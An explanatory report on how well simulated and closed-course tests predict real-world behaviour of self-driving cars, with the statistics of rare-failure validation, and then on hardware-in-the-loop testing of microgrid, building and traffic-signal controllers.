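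The researchers measured the largest deviation between two paths, using a scale on which 1 represents a metre in position or a second in timing. Real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11. The five simulations of a single run also differed from one another, by 1 to 4 on average. The simulator always behaves the same way when given the same inputs, so this variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

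Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulation could produce broadly similar runs but could not guarantee how the real car would behave. They suggest that test cases are more likely to be reproducible on the track if their results vary little between simulations. Large variation may be a sign that the driving software is too sensitive to small changes.

They also replayed the recordings of the six unsafe track runs to see what had gone wrong:

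- In four runs, Apollo kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and trying to pass.
- In one, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.
- In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

The last fault would not have shown up in the Michigan tests of Autoware, which gave the software the exact positions of all other road users. The researchers diagnosed the causes only for the track runs, so it is unclear whether the simulated car failed for the same reasons. If the causes differ, a fix that works in simulation may not help the real car.

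### From a virtual car to a physical one

The GoMentum study covered seven cases with one car and one scenario, so it gives little evidence of how often results carry over in general. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran far more cases by using a car one-sixteenth of normal size. It drove at up to 3 mph around an 11-metre track with no traffic, and its only task was to stay on the road. The researchers built a virtual copy of the car and track, and matched the virtual camera to the real one.

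Three neural networks steered the car using its camera images. The researchers trained two versions of each, one on 30 laps of virtual driving and the other on 30 laps of physical driving. All six versions then completed 50 laps without leaving the road, so the comparison was fair in one way: each version was competent in its own environment. But because the virtual and physical cars ran separately trained versions, some of the differences between them may come from the training.

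Under normal conditions, the steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between the two environments, but the cars' positions on the road differed significantly. The physical car followed a more jagged path and corrected its steering more often, possibly because its images were noisier and its wheels took time to respond. A developer who compared only the steering commands would have wrongly concluded that the behaviour carried over.

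The researchers then made the task harder by altering the camera images as the car drove. They used 19 effects, including blur, artificial fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths. With three networks, this gave 285 cases, and each case consisted of one lap in each environment. Adding up the results for the three networks gives the following totals:

| Result of the lap | Virtual car | Physical car |
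|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the road | 88 | 79 |
| Left the road but recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the road and did not recover | 152 | 191 |

The pass rates were similar, at 31 per cent for the virtual car and 28 per cent for the physical one, but results for individual cases often differed. Stocco and colleagues gave each lap a severity score, which was higher if the car failed to recover or left the road early in the lap. The score was the same in both environments in 165 cases (58 per cent). The physical car did worse in 76 (27 per cent) and the virtual car in 44 (15 per cent).

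Some of these differences are only a matter of degree, such as leaving the road slightly earlier, but others change whether the car passes the test. In a separate analysis of 86 cases that passed in simulation, Stocco and colleagues found that 25 failed on the physical car. In 21 of those, the car left the road and did not recover. A developer who relied on the simulation alone would have wrongly expected the car to pass all 25.

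The pattern was different for adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to make a network steer the wrong way. In 36 such cases, the physical car never did worse than the virtual one. It passed 10 of the 32 cases that the virtual car failed, so nearly a third of the simulated failures were false alarms. Stocco and colleagues think noise in the real images made the attack less effective. They conclude that developers can reliably test for such attacks in simulation alone, which seems too strong given that they tested one method of attack on one small track.

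In all these tests, even those on the physical car, software altered the images after the camera had taken them. The results therefore show how the car handled a digital effect, such as simulated fog, in two environments. It may handle real fog differently.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

If some simulated passes are wrong, developers need a way to find them without repeating every test physically. Stocco and colleagues tried using the steering network's uncertainty. They ran each image through the network many times, randomly switching off some of its connections, and measured how much the steering command varied. Larger variation indicated greater uncertainty.

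If they had repeated only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty, they would have run 42 physical tests instead of 86 and caught 21 of the 25 failures.

The researchers describe this as missing just 5 per cent, which is correct as a share of all 86 cases, but the four missed cases make up 16 per cent of the failures. In all four, the car left the road and did not recover. The researchers also used the same experiment to set the cut-off and to measure its success, so it might work less well with a different car or track. The method makes sense for deciding which physical tests to run first, but is harder to justify as a reason to skip the rest.

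### From the track to public roads

Neither team went on to test its car on a public road. Their results show how well simulation predicts a physical test in a closed setting, but not how well that test predicts what happens in traffic.

Crash records could help show whether test results carry over, but only for a system already in many cars. Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver does not react to an imminent collision, is a good candidate. Testers can rate it by driving cars towards dummies on a track, and the same models then spend years on public roads. If the ratings predict performance on real roads, models with better ratings should have fewer of the crashes the system is designed to prevent.

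Comparing models directly could be misleading, because people who buy cars with the best systems may also drive more carefully or on safer roads. One way to check is to look at crashes the system can't prevent, such as being hit from behind while waiting at a red light. If the top-rated models have fewer of those too, the brakes probably don't explain the whole difference.

Test ratings need to be compared with daytime and night-time crashes separately. A camera that recognises a pedestrian in daylight may miss the same person on an unlit road, so a daytime rating could predict daytime crashes well and night-time crashes poorly. An average over the whole day would hide this difference. A rating from night-time track tests would be more relevant to crashes in the dark if the lighting and the dummy's clothing resemble those in real crashes.

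Ratings can also rely partly on simulation. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has a virtual testing protocol that requires physical checks. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the protocol lets the virtual car have idealised perception in some circumstances. Results obtained this way, like Autoware's scores, leave out perception errors.

### The wider evidence

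People in the field say they need better evidence on this. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 researchers and practitioners and identified the gap between simulation and real-world testing as one of seven areas that need work. The 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed show how researchers have approached that gap, but the review covers differences between simulation and reality, not between closed courses and public roads.

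Of the 235 studies, 179 try to narrow the gap, for instance with more realistic images or traffic, and the other 56 only measure it. Only 132 of the 235 directly compare simulated results with matching real ones. The rest rely on other kinds of evidence, such as whether a perception program performs better after training on improved images, or offer no real evaluation.

A bigger problem for judging whether a verdict would carry over is that few of the studies report safety outcomes, such as collisions or failed tests. Only 34 do, while some 107 compare what the sensors or perception software detect and 96 compare how the car drives. Just three report all four kinds of measure that the review distinguishes, the fourth being the physical motion of the vehicle.

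A difference between simulation and reality in one measure may or may not affect the next. If a simulated pedestrian has the wrong skin texture, the car may still detect the pedestrian at the same moment and brake in the same way. But if the simulated brakes respond a fraction of a second too early, a car that would narrowly hit the pedestrian on the road may stop just in time in simulation. To find out which differences matter, researchers would have to change one at a time and trace its effect from the sensors through the car's behaviour to the test verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not tell from their data how many studies had done this.

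Tests on real data also have limits. A recording from a real street can show whether software detects the cars in it, but not what would have happened if the software had braked, because the recording continues unchanged. Agreement among several simulators is weak evidence that they are right, since they may share the same mistakes.

Other researchers would also find it hard to check much of this work, because the review found no publicly available code, data or other test material for 188 of the 235 studies. Even good evidence can go out of date, because retraining the driving software or changing a sensor can alter which differences matter.

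Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend running the same tests in simulation and in reality, and reporting all four combinations of pass and fail. A single agreement figure would not distinguish false confidence from false alarms. They also suggest reporting cases close to the pass mark separately, because a small inaccuracy can change the verdict in those cases.

A stricter pass mark in simulation reduces false confidence but increases false alarms. In the GoMentum case that produced the only example of false confidence, the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian. To reject that case, a tester would have to raise the simulation pass mark from 2.5 metres to more than 5.85. Only one of the seven cases would then pass, and false alarms among the 23 track runs would rise from 3 to 15.

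## How many test runs would show that rare failures are rare enough?

Even if every test-track result held on the street, a developer would still have to decide how many successful test runs are enough. Crashes are rare, so a dangerous car can look safe for a long time. Human drivers crash about three times per million miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a three-in-four chance of completing 10,000 miles without a crash.

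### What a run of passes rules out

Let p be the chance that the car fails any single run. If the runs are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the next, the chance of passing n runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, a tester can rule out a value of p with 95 per cent confidence if a car that bad would pass every run no more than 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so the number of passes needed is about 3/p. To show that a car fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

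The shortcut is less accurate for a handful of runs, but the exact formula still works. Ten passes in ten runs are consistent with any failure rate up to 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26 per cent. The Tesla that passed all ten of its cases at Mcity could therefore fail a quarter of such cases. This bound also assumes that the cases were drawn at random, but the testers picked them to cover every risk level.

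The same calculation applies to miles driven. To show that a car crashes no more often than the human rate of three per million miles, a tester needs 3 ÷ 0.000003, or a million miles without a crash. One car driving day and night at 20 mph would take 5.7 years to cover that distance.

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest miles, but it rejects many good cars. A car twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 crashes per million miles and have only a 22 per cent chance of driving that distance without one. Even a car ten times as safe would fail the test about a quarter of the time. The tester can decide in advance to allow one crash, but the distance then rises to about 1.6 million miles.

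A tester can't keep driving after a crash until the average looks acceptable, because this gives a bad car extra chances to pass. The zero-failure formula also appears in ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car has malfunctioned. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving* (2025) that a failure ends such a test. If the failure is serious enough, the developer has to modify the system and start again from zero.

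### The distance needed for fatal crashes

Deaths are far rarer than crashes. In 2016, two researchers at the American research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they cause fewer of them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used American figures for 2013 and imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving at 25 mph, 24 hours a day:

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
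|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| The car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

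The first row is the zero-failure bound. The second row is much higher because the tester has to wait for failures and count them. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

At the mileage in the third row, testers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if a car really is 20 per cent safer. After 5 billion miles, they would have only a 50 per cent chance. Smaller improvements are harder to detect. A car that is 5 per cent safer would need 215 billion miles of testing, which would take the fleet nearly 10,000 years.

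The crash column gives 1.6 million miles rather than one million because it uses a lower human crash rate, 1.9 per million miles. That rate covers only reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock estimate a rate of 3.8 when unreported crashes are included, which would halve the required distance.

Kalra and Paddock call their results optimistic, partly because they treat the human fatality rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If testing took two decades, a car could match the human rate from the start of testing and still fall short of the current one.

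A larger fleet of 5,000 cars would drive the 275 million miles in three months, but a company that runs 5,000 cars on public roads day and night has already deployed them. Driving the same distance on a closed course would not help much, because the formula applies to road safety only if the test miles resemble road miles, and laps of an empty track do not.

### Making dangerous encounters more common

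Most of those billions of miles would be uneventful, and importance sampling is a way to skip much of that driving. The tester makes dangerous encounters more common than they are on the road, then gives each resulting crash less weight. Zhao and Peng (2017), in *From the Lab to the Street*, compare this to corrosion testing. Carmakers expose a car to concentrated salt and calculate what the damage would have been in normal use, instead of leaving the car outside for ten years to see whether it rusts.

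The estimate is:

crash rate = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here, n is the number of runs, xᵢ is everything the other road users do in run i, and cᵢ is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The weight of the run is P/q, where P is the probability of xᵢ in natural traffic and q is its probability in the test.

Suppose one kind of cut-in happens naturally in 1 of 100,000 runs, and the tester stages it in 1 of 10. Each run that includes it has a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.1, or 1/10,000. If 20 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, all of them after the cut-in, the estimate is 20 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or 2 crashes per million runs. In natural traffic, the tester would need about 10 million runs to see 20 crashes.

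The saving applies only to the encounter that the tester made more common. About 900 of the 1,000 runs were ordinary driving, and each had a weight slightly above 1. One crash among them would raise the estimate from 2 per million to more than 1,100 per million. If none of them ends in a crash, the zero-failure bound shows only that the car crashes in fewer than about 1 in 300 ordinary runs. The figure of 2 per million therefore relies on assuming that ordinary driving is safe.

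That assumption may be wrong for self-driving cars. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 per cent of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Their simulator, which uses a model of a human driver to judge danger, may not make such crashes more common in testing.

### Accelerated tests in simulation and on the track

Early work applied importance sampling to short encounters between a few vehicles. Zhao and Peng studied following another car and being cut off by one, and claimed that the method reduced the required testing by a factor of 300 to 100,000. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) reports that earlier researchers had achieved a factor of 2,000 to 20,000 for lane changes in simulation.

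Longer drives in heavy traffic are harder to test this way because the weights for each altered action multiply. If a tester makes 20 separate actions twice as likely, a run that includes all of them has a weight of about one in a million. With hundreds of altered actions, a few runs with unusually large weights can largely determine the estimate and make it unreliable.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, dealt with this by changing very little of the surrounding traffic's behaviour. They made at most one vehicle at a time behave more dangerously than usual, as in the later Driving Intelligence Test. On their simulated highway, they changed less than 2 per cent of the manoeuvres made by vehicles near the tested car.

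They also allowed for mistakes in judging which actions are dangerous. In one setting, the selected vehicle still follows its natural behaviour half the time, so no single action can have a weight above 2. Without this precaution, the simulator would rarely stage an action wrongly rated as almost harmless, and a crash caused by that action could have a very large weight.

The 2021 tests took place entirely in simulation, with models of two self-driving cars. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, extended the method to a real car. They trained a neural network to choose how often the selected vehicle should do something dangerous. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so they discarded more than 99 per cent of the data and trained the network only on moments that could affect whether a crash occurred.

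The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware. It drove on Mcity's urban roads and on a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility, another closed course in Michigan. All other traffic was virtual, as in the later Lincoln runs at Mcity.

The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent. In natural traffic, reaching that precision takes about 30 crashes.

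| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in accelerated test | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, simulation, first car model | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021, simulation, second car model | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023, simulation, 400 metres of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023, simulation, 25 kilometres of three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
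| 2023, real car, highway loop | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023, real car, Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The track results look about 100 times better than most of the simulated ones, but they aren't comparable because the track tests used a simpler model of human driving. Feng and colleagues expected to need around 10,000 laps with the full traffic model, too many for a university team. The 156 and 117 runs therefore estimate how often the Lincoln would crash in the simplified traffic. Nobody drove the 25 million laps in the comparison, since they would total 100 million kilometres.

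The experiment does show that a real car can complete an accelerated test in a practical number of runs. A factor of about 1,000 is a safer estimate of how much the method would reduce the test miles needed in realistic traffic. That reduction would still leave 8.8 million of Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles.

### What the weights depend on

Every weight includes P, the probability of an event in natural traffic, and P comes from a model. If the cut-in from the earlier example happens once in 10,000 runs instead of once in 100,000, the true crash rate is 20 per million, ten times the estimate. More runs would narrow the margin of error around the estimate but would not correct it.

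Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that, on average, the accelerated test gives the same crash rate as an unaccelerated test in the same simulated traffic. Their simulations support this, including for separate types of crash. This is good evidence that the weighting works, but it does not show that the simulated traffic matches traffic on a real road.

Two results for Autoware suggest that the crash rate can depend heavily on the test setting. If 30 crashes would take 21 million runs at Mcity, the 2023 crash rate was about 1.4 per million runs. In the 2025 assessment, Autoware crashed about three times per thousand miles in a simulated Mcity. The runs may not have been a mile long, and the 2025 team used a newer version of Autoware and a different traffic model, so we can't single out the traffic model as the cause. Still, the rates differ roughly a thousandfold, which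 is a reason not to treat either as a property of the car alone.

An estimate of the failure rate leaves out any event that has zero probability in the model. In their 2021 study, Feng and colleagues calculated the probability of each manoeuvre from how often drivers made it in recordings from Michigan, using only highway driving in daylight on dry roads. If no driver in the data made a manoeuvre in a given situation, its probability was zero and the simulator never produced it. Staging it by hand would not change the estimate, because its weight would also be zero.

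The recordings contained only about 14,000 lane changes, so by the zero-failure bound, a manoeuvre that never appears among them could still occur as often as once in every 4,700 lane changes. The tester avoids driving billions of miles in the test car but still needs a great deal of data on how other people drive.

Both studies also left out much of what can go wrong. The 2021 simulation did not test perception, and the 2023 experiments varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. A crash rate from either study doesn't show how the vehicle would handle heavy rain or a mattress lying in the road.

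### When the software changes

A statistical bound applies to the software version that drove the miles. If an update changes how the car brakes, miles driven before the update may no longer count. Feng and colleagues note that a changed vehicle may need a completely new test.

Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would cover about 1.8 million miles a month. If the developer released an update every month and counted only the current version's miles, each version could just about complete the zero-failure test for reported crashes, but none would reach the 3.9 million miles needed for the injury test. To count earlier miles as well, the developer would have to show that the update did not make the car worse in any situation those miles covered. This is hard for a neural network, since retraining it to fix one fault can change its behaviour in other situations.

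Accelerated simulation makes it easier to restart testing. In the 2021 study, testing the first car model took about three minutes on 500 processor cores, compared with 19 hours in natural traffic. But the study used simple car models, and testing Autoware's full decision-making software in 2025 took 936 hours of computing.

### Other ways to reduce the driving

Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce the road testing needed under ISO 21448. Their main example is an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes when nothing is in the way, which could cause a rear-end collision.

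Testers can set a limit on unnecessary braking instead of collisions. Suppose only one unnecessary stop in 20 leads to a collision. The acceptable rate of unnecessary stops is then 20 times the acceptable collision rate, so the required test distance falls by a factor of 20. This reduction is valid if the figure of one in 20 is right, but that figure is an estimate, and the standard calculation does not account for its uncertainty.

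Testers can also split the fault into steps. Before the car brakes unnecessarily, its software must predict a collision that will not happen. These false predictions may be much more common than unnecessary braking, so testers can measure their frequency sooner. They then multiply that frequency by the share of false predictions that lead to braking. Recordings from older cars could help to estimate the share, but there is no established way to show that those recordings are representative of the new system. Combining the two estimates also reduces certainty, because if each has 95 per cent confidence, the result is guaranteed only 90 per cent confidence.

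A third approach relies on backup systems. If a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million. Testers could check each sensor in about 3,000 encounters instead of testing the pair in 3 million. But if 1 per cent of each sensor's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as heavy snow, the pair fails about 11 times in a million encounters.

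Testers could also accept less certainty. At 50 per cent confidence, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, the required distance falls by about three-quarters. Lowering the confidence level doesn't make the car safer, and a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass half of the time. Betschinske and colleagues give this approach their lowest rating for validity.

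The researchers give scenario-based testing, the kind that test towns are best suited to, a middling rating for both validity and readiness for use. Simulated road driving gets the same rating for validity but the lowest for readiness, and it requires detailed knowledge of the system's inner workings. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and the car-parts maker Continental funded the work. The researchers found substantial shortcomings or missing steps in all ten approaches and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

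## What do test sites show about automatic controllers of power, water and traffic signals?

The commands of a controller that runs a power grid, a water system or a set of traffic signals change the conditions it measures next. If it orders a battery to supply more power, the grid's frequency rises, and the controller has to respond to the new frequency. Testers therefore can't script those conditions in advance, as they can script the traffic around a self-driving car in Michigan's cut-in cases.

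The effects can also pass through other equipment before they return. A longer green light at one junction sends more cars to the next, where the queue may grow until it blocks the first. Starting a pump lowers the pressure in its supply pipe, which may cause a second pump to start.

A tester therefore needs a network that reacts. Laboratories usually simulate the network and connect the real controller to it. These tests are good at showing whether the controller sends the right commands and keeps a small network stable. They show much less about how the controller would behave among thousands of devices it does not control.

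### A real controller on a simulated grid

A microgrid is a section of the power grid that can disconnect from the rest and run on its own generators and batteries. It is called an island while it is disconnected. Its controller decides how much power each source supplies, which customers stay connected and when to rejoin the main grid.

Xie, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Microgrid Controller*, tested a commercial Siemens controller at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Golden, Colorado, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The controller was real, but the grid was a computer model of the Bronzeville microgrid in Chicago, with extra solar panels and batteries. The two exchanged signals in a loop:

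1. The simulator recalculated the state of the grid every 200 microseconds, about 83 times in each cycle of the 60 Hz supply.
2. It sent the controller 147 measurements, such as voltage, frequency and power, and 26 status signals, such as whether a circuit breaker was open.
3. The controller sent back 26 set points, which are target values for the power sources, and 28 on-off commands.
4. The simulated batteries, solar plants and breakers carried out the commands, which changed the next measurements.

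The signals travelled over DNP3, a standard communication protocol for utility equipment, so the test covered the controller's communications as well as its decisions.

After a baseline run, the researchers tested the controller in five situations:

| Situation | What the controller had to do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Total blackout at 7 a.m., with batteries 80 per cent charged and the generator off | Restart the microgrid and supply critical customers for as long as possible | Power lasted 11.74 hours |
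| Changing demand and sunshine | Keep the frequency near 60 Hz | Largest deviation 0.18 per cent, or 0.11 Hz |
| High voltage caused by strong sun and low demand | Bring the voltage under control | Success, but no figures |
| Fault on the main grid, which made a relay disconnect the microgrid | Keep the island running, or restart it | Success, but no figures |
| Main grid restored | Match its voltage and frequency, then reconnect | Reconnected without disruption |

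These results don't show how close the microgrid came to failing after the fault or during the high voltage, two of the most important cases for safety.

### What counts as a pass

The tests follow the *Utility Microgrid Controller Test Plan* (2023), which the laboratory wrote with EPRI, an American electricity research institute. The plan gives clear pass criteria for procedures. When restarting after a blackout, for example, the controller must have permission to begin, isolate the microgrid first, reconnect customers in the right order and pause if the voltage or frequency triggers an alarm.

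The controller must wait until the two sides match before reconnecting to the main grid, because closing the breaker sooner could cause a damaging surge of current. The plan suggests a difference of less than 0.1 Hz in frequency, 3 per cent in voltage and 10 degrees in phase (how far one side's cycle runs ahead of the other's). Xie and colleagues set stricter limits for frequency (0.05 Hz) and phase (about 3 degrees).

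Other measures have no pass mark. The plan says only that it is better for the microgrid to meet a higher share of critical demand. It also says that higher is better for the share of time that critical customers spend without power, which must be a mistake.

Before the microgrid shut down, the Siemens controller supplied 13,203 of the 14,094 kilowatt-hours that critical customers needed, or 93.68 per cent. The test plan's measure counts only demand before a shutdown, so a microgrid that met all demand for an hour and then shut down would score 100 per cent. Over the full 24 hours of the planned test, critical customers needed 31,406 kilowatt-hours, and the controller supplied 42 per cent of that.

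The batteries ran low as the solar power faded, so the early shutdown does not prove that the controller made a mistake. In the baseline run, with the generator on, the microgrid supplied its critical customers for all 24 hours. To judge the controller, the researchers would need to compare it with another controller using the same batteries and sunshine.

The plan also assumes that engineers have tested each component separately. A controller could restart the microgrid in the right order and pass, even if the real battery would trip when customers' equipment came back on.

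### Adding real power equipment

A more demanding test connects real power equipment as well as the controller. *Power-Hardware-in-the-Loop Experiments of a Microgrid With a Grid-Forming Battery Inverter* (Pratt, Prabakar and Symko-Davies, 2025) reports such a test for Borrego Springs, a desert community in California at the end of a single transmission line.

An inverter turns direct current from a battery or solar panel into alternating current. Most inverters follow the grid's frequency, but a local grid disconnected from the main one needs at least one source to set the frequency. Borrego Springs had used diesel generators to do this, and the local utility wanted to use a battery inverter instead.

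The laboratory used the same microgrid controller as the town and a real inverter from the same product line as the town's. The inverter could supply only 88 kilowatts, so the researchers multiplied its current by 11.36 in the simulation to represent a 1-megawatt unit.

The controller had to reduce the power flowing to or from the main grid below 50 kilowatts before disconnecting. It disconnected at about 40 kilowatts, and the frequency dipped to 59.89 Hz before settling at 59.98 Hz. In a harder test, demand suddenly rose by 200 kilowatts and the frequency fell to 59.58 Hz, but the inverter brought it back above 59.94 Hz within 75 milliseconds.

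An ultracapacitor can release stored energy very quickly. The simulated one should have supplied about 20 kilowatts when the microgrid disconnected, but it did not respond. The dip lasted less than 100 milliseconds, and the ultracapacitor needed 190 milliseconds to reach full power. Pratt and colleagues think that its modelled controls were too slow. Only a test of the real device would show whether Borrego Springs has the same problem.

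Scaling up small equipment also introduces errors. The simulated power was within 3 per cent of the correct value when the inverter ran at a quarter to about half of its capacity, but the error was 33 per cent when it ran at 8 per cent of capacity.

An earlier test had a more serious problem. *Site-Specific Evaluation of Microgrid Controller Using Controller and Power-Hardware-in-the-Loop* (Prabakar, Pratt and colleagues, 2019) describes using a half-megawatt inverter to represent a 26-megawatt solar plant, 52 times its size. The scaling magnified small distortions in the current, and the set-up became unstable when the inverter reached about a third of its capacity. The researchers traced the instability to the scaling, but a less careful team might have blamed the inverter or the controller.

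The researchers solved the problem by sending the simulator the inverter's calculated power instead of its raw current, but this may also have hidden some distortions that a real plant would produce. They warned that the real microgrid might experience extra disturbances when it disconnected or reconnected. After the 2025 experiments, the utility still planned field tests.

### Learned controllers in real buildings

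The controllers in these tests follow rules and calculations that engineers wrote. Other controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions, receives a score for each result and gradually changes its behaviour to improve the score. This training usually happens in simulation, because early mistakes could leave a building freezing or a junction blocked.

Few learned controllers have been tested outside a simulator. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review in which only 11 per cent of studies of learned building controllers used real buildings.

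It also describes an experiment by Silvestri and colleagues, who trained a controller on a simplified model of a building and then used it in the real one. In simulation, the controller matched an idealised predictive controller at regulating temperature but used 29 per cent more energy. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what appears to be the same experiment, with energy savings of 15 to 50 per cent and a 25 per cent improvement in comfort over two summer months in the real building.

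The controller did not necessarily perform better in the real building. In simulation, it was compared with a controller that was close to the best possible, whereas savings in a real building are usually measured against the building's ordinary controls. To measure the effect of moving from simulation to a real building, researchers would have to compare the same two controllers in both settings, in similar weather.

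A trial in a home compared a learned controller with a predictive one, which plans ahead using a mathematical model of the building. The learned controller reduced the heat pump's energy use by 20.9 per cent and the predictive one by 18.1 per cent, relative to a constant thermostat setting and adjusted for the weather. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes these savings as similar and says the result applies only to the two versions tested.

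*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) reports that a controller trained only in a detailed simulation ran a real home's heating without further training. One of the main differences between the simulation and the house was the warmth from sunlight, which is hard to model accurately. A room with underfloor heating can overheat when the sun comes out because the floor keeps releasing heat after the controller turns the heating off.

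### Learned traffic signals

The evidence for learned traffic signals is weaker. Several recent studies report large improvements over signals that adjust to the cars they detect, but only in simulation:

- *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports 11 to 32 per cent less delay at one intersection.
- Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, report 4.9 to 19.9 per cent less delay along a road in Coral Gables, Florida. "Real-world" in the title refers to the traffic data they used to adjust the simulation.

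*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) uses real traffic counts and the real layout of a junction in Kuwait, but relies on the simulator's default values for several other settings.

Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, examined what might go wrong when a learned controller reaches the street. They trained controllers in one traffic simulator and tested them in a second, which played the part of the real world. They first adjusted the two simulators to give similar results, then changed one thing at a time in the second. The changes included:

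- noisy or broken sensors, and sensors that detected only cars close to the stop line;
- delays of 20 to 60 seconds before a command took effect;
- rules that banned certain changes of signal;
- different driving behaviour, such as in rain or snow; and
- different goals, such as lower emissions or greater safety.

Performance fell with every type of change. Delayed commands had the largest effect on travel times. The controllers made a decision every 10 seconds, so a command delayed by 20 seconds took effect after the queues had changed and the controller had made two more decisions.

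Delay was also the easiest problem to reduce. Predicting what traffic would be like when a command took effect recovered most of the lost performance. Remedies for some other problems, including broken sensors, sometimes made traffic worse than doing nothing. A city therefore can't assume that a remedy that worked at one junction will work at the next.

These experiments left out pedestrians and used no real equipment. *Reproducible and Low-cost Sim-to-Real Environment for Traffic Signal Control* (Zhang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model road 14 feet square with real cameras and signal controllers. This setup can expose problems with the equipment, but model vehicles do not brake or queue like real traffic.

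### What a full-size site adds

At a full-size isolated site, testers can measure how long a command takes to travel through the radios, computers and switches, and see what happens when a sensor gets dirty, a valve sticks or a cable works loose. Wear takes time to develop, so testers learn more about it from a site that runs for years than from a two-week test, though they can save time by installing worn parts.

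Test sites also let engineers break things deliberately. At CITE, they could have cut a power line or stopped a pump, and no homes would have lost electricity or water.

Size is particularly important in water systems. When a valve closes suddenly, the pressure behind it rises by:

pressure rise = density of water × speed of the pressure wave × change in flow speed

If the wave travels at 1,000 metres per second, stopping water that was moving at 1 metre per second raises the pressure by 1,000 × 1,000 × 1, or a million pascals. This is about ten times atmospheric pressure.

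The pressure rises by the full amount only if the valve closes before the wave travels to the far end of the pipe and back. The round trip takes two seconds in a 1-kilometre pipe, but a fiftieth of a second in a 10-metre laboratory pipe. A valve that closes in one second could damage the long pipe while barely affecting the short one, so a controller that passed the laboratory test might still be dangerous.

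### What an isolated site cannot reproduce

Even a town-sized site is tiny compared with a national grid. Large generators contain heavy spinning parts, and their inertia slows any change in frequency. When a grid suddenly loses some of its supply, the frequency initially falls at this rate:

rate of fall = f × P / (2 × H × S)

Here, f is the normal frequency, P is the lost power and S is the total capacity of the generators. H is the number of seconds the generators could run at full capacity on the energy stored in their spinning parts, and 4 seconds is a reasonable value.

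If a 60 Hz grid with 10 megawatts of generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 1 megawatt of generation, its frequency starts to fall by 60 × 1 / (2 × 4 × 10), or 0.75 Hz per second. On a 30,000-megawatt grid with the same inertia constant, the frequency would fall 3,000 times more slowly. A small site is therefore a harsh test of how quickly a controller responds to a local loss, but it reveals little about problems that occur only in large networks, such as generators hundreds of kilometres apart speeding up and slowing down against each other.

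A live network also contains equipment from many decades and manufacturers. A test site can include old equipment, as CITE's planners intended, but it can't include every combination. Some important differences may be settings that a technician changed years ago and nobody recorded.

Demand also changes in response to the controller. If better signals shorten the queues on one road, drivers may switch to it from other routes. After a power cut, many fridges and air conditioners start at once. Xie and colleagues had measurements only for whole power lines, so they gave each group of customers a fixed share of the total. Their model could not show one group reacting differently from another.

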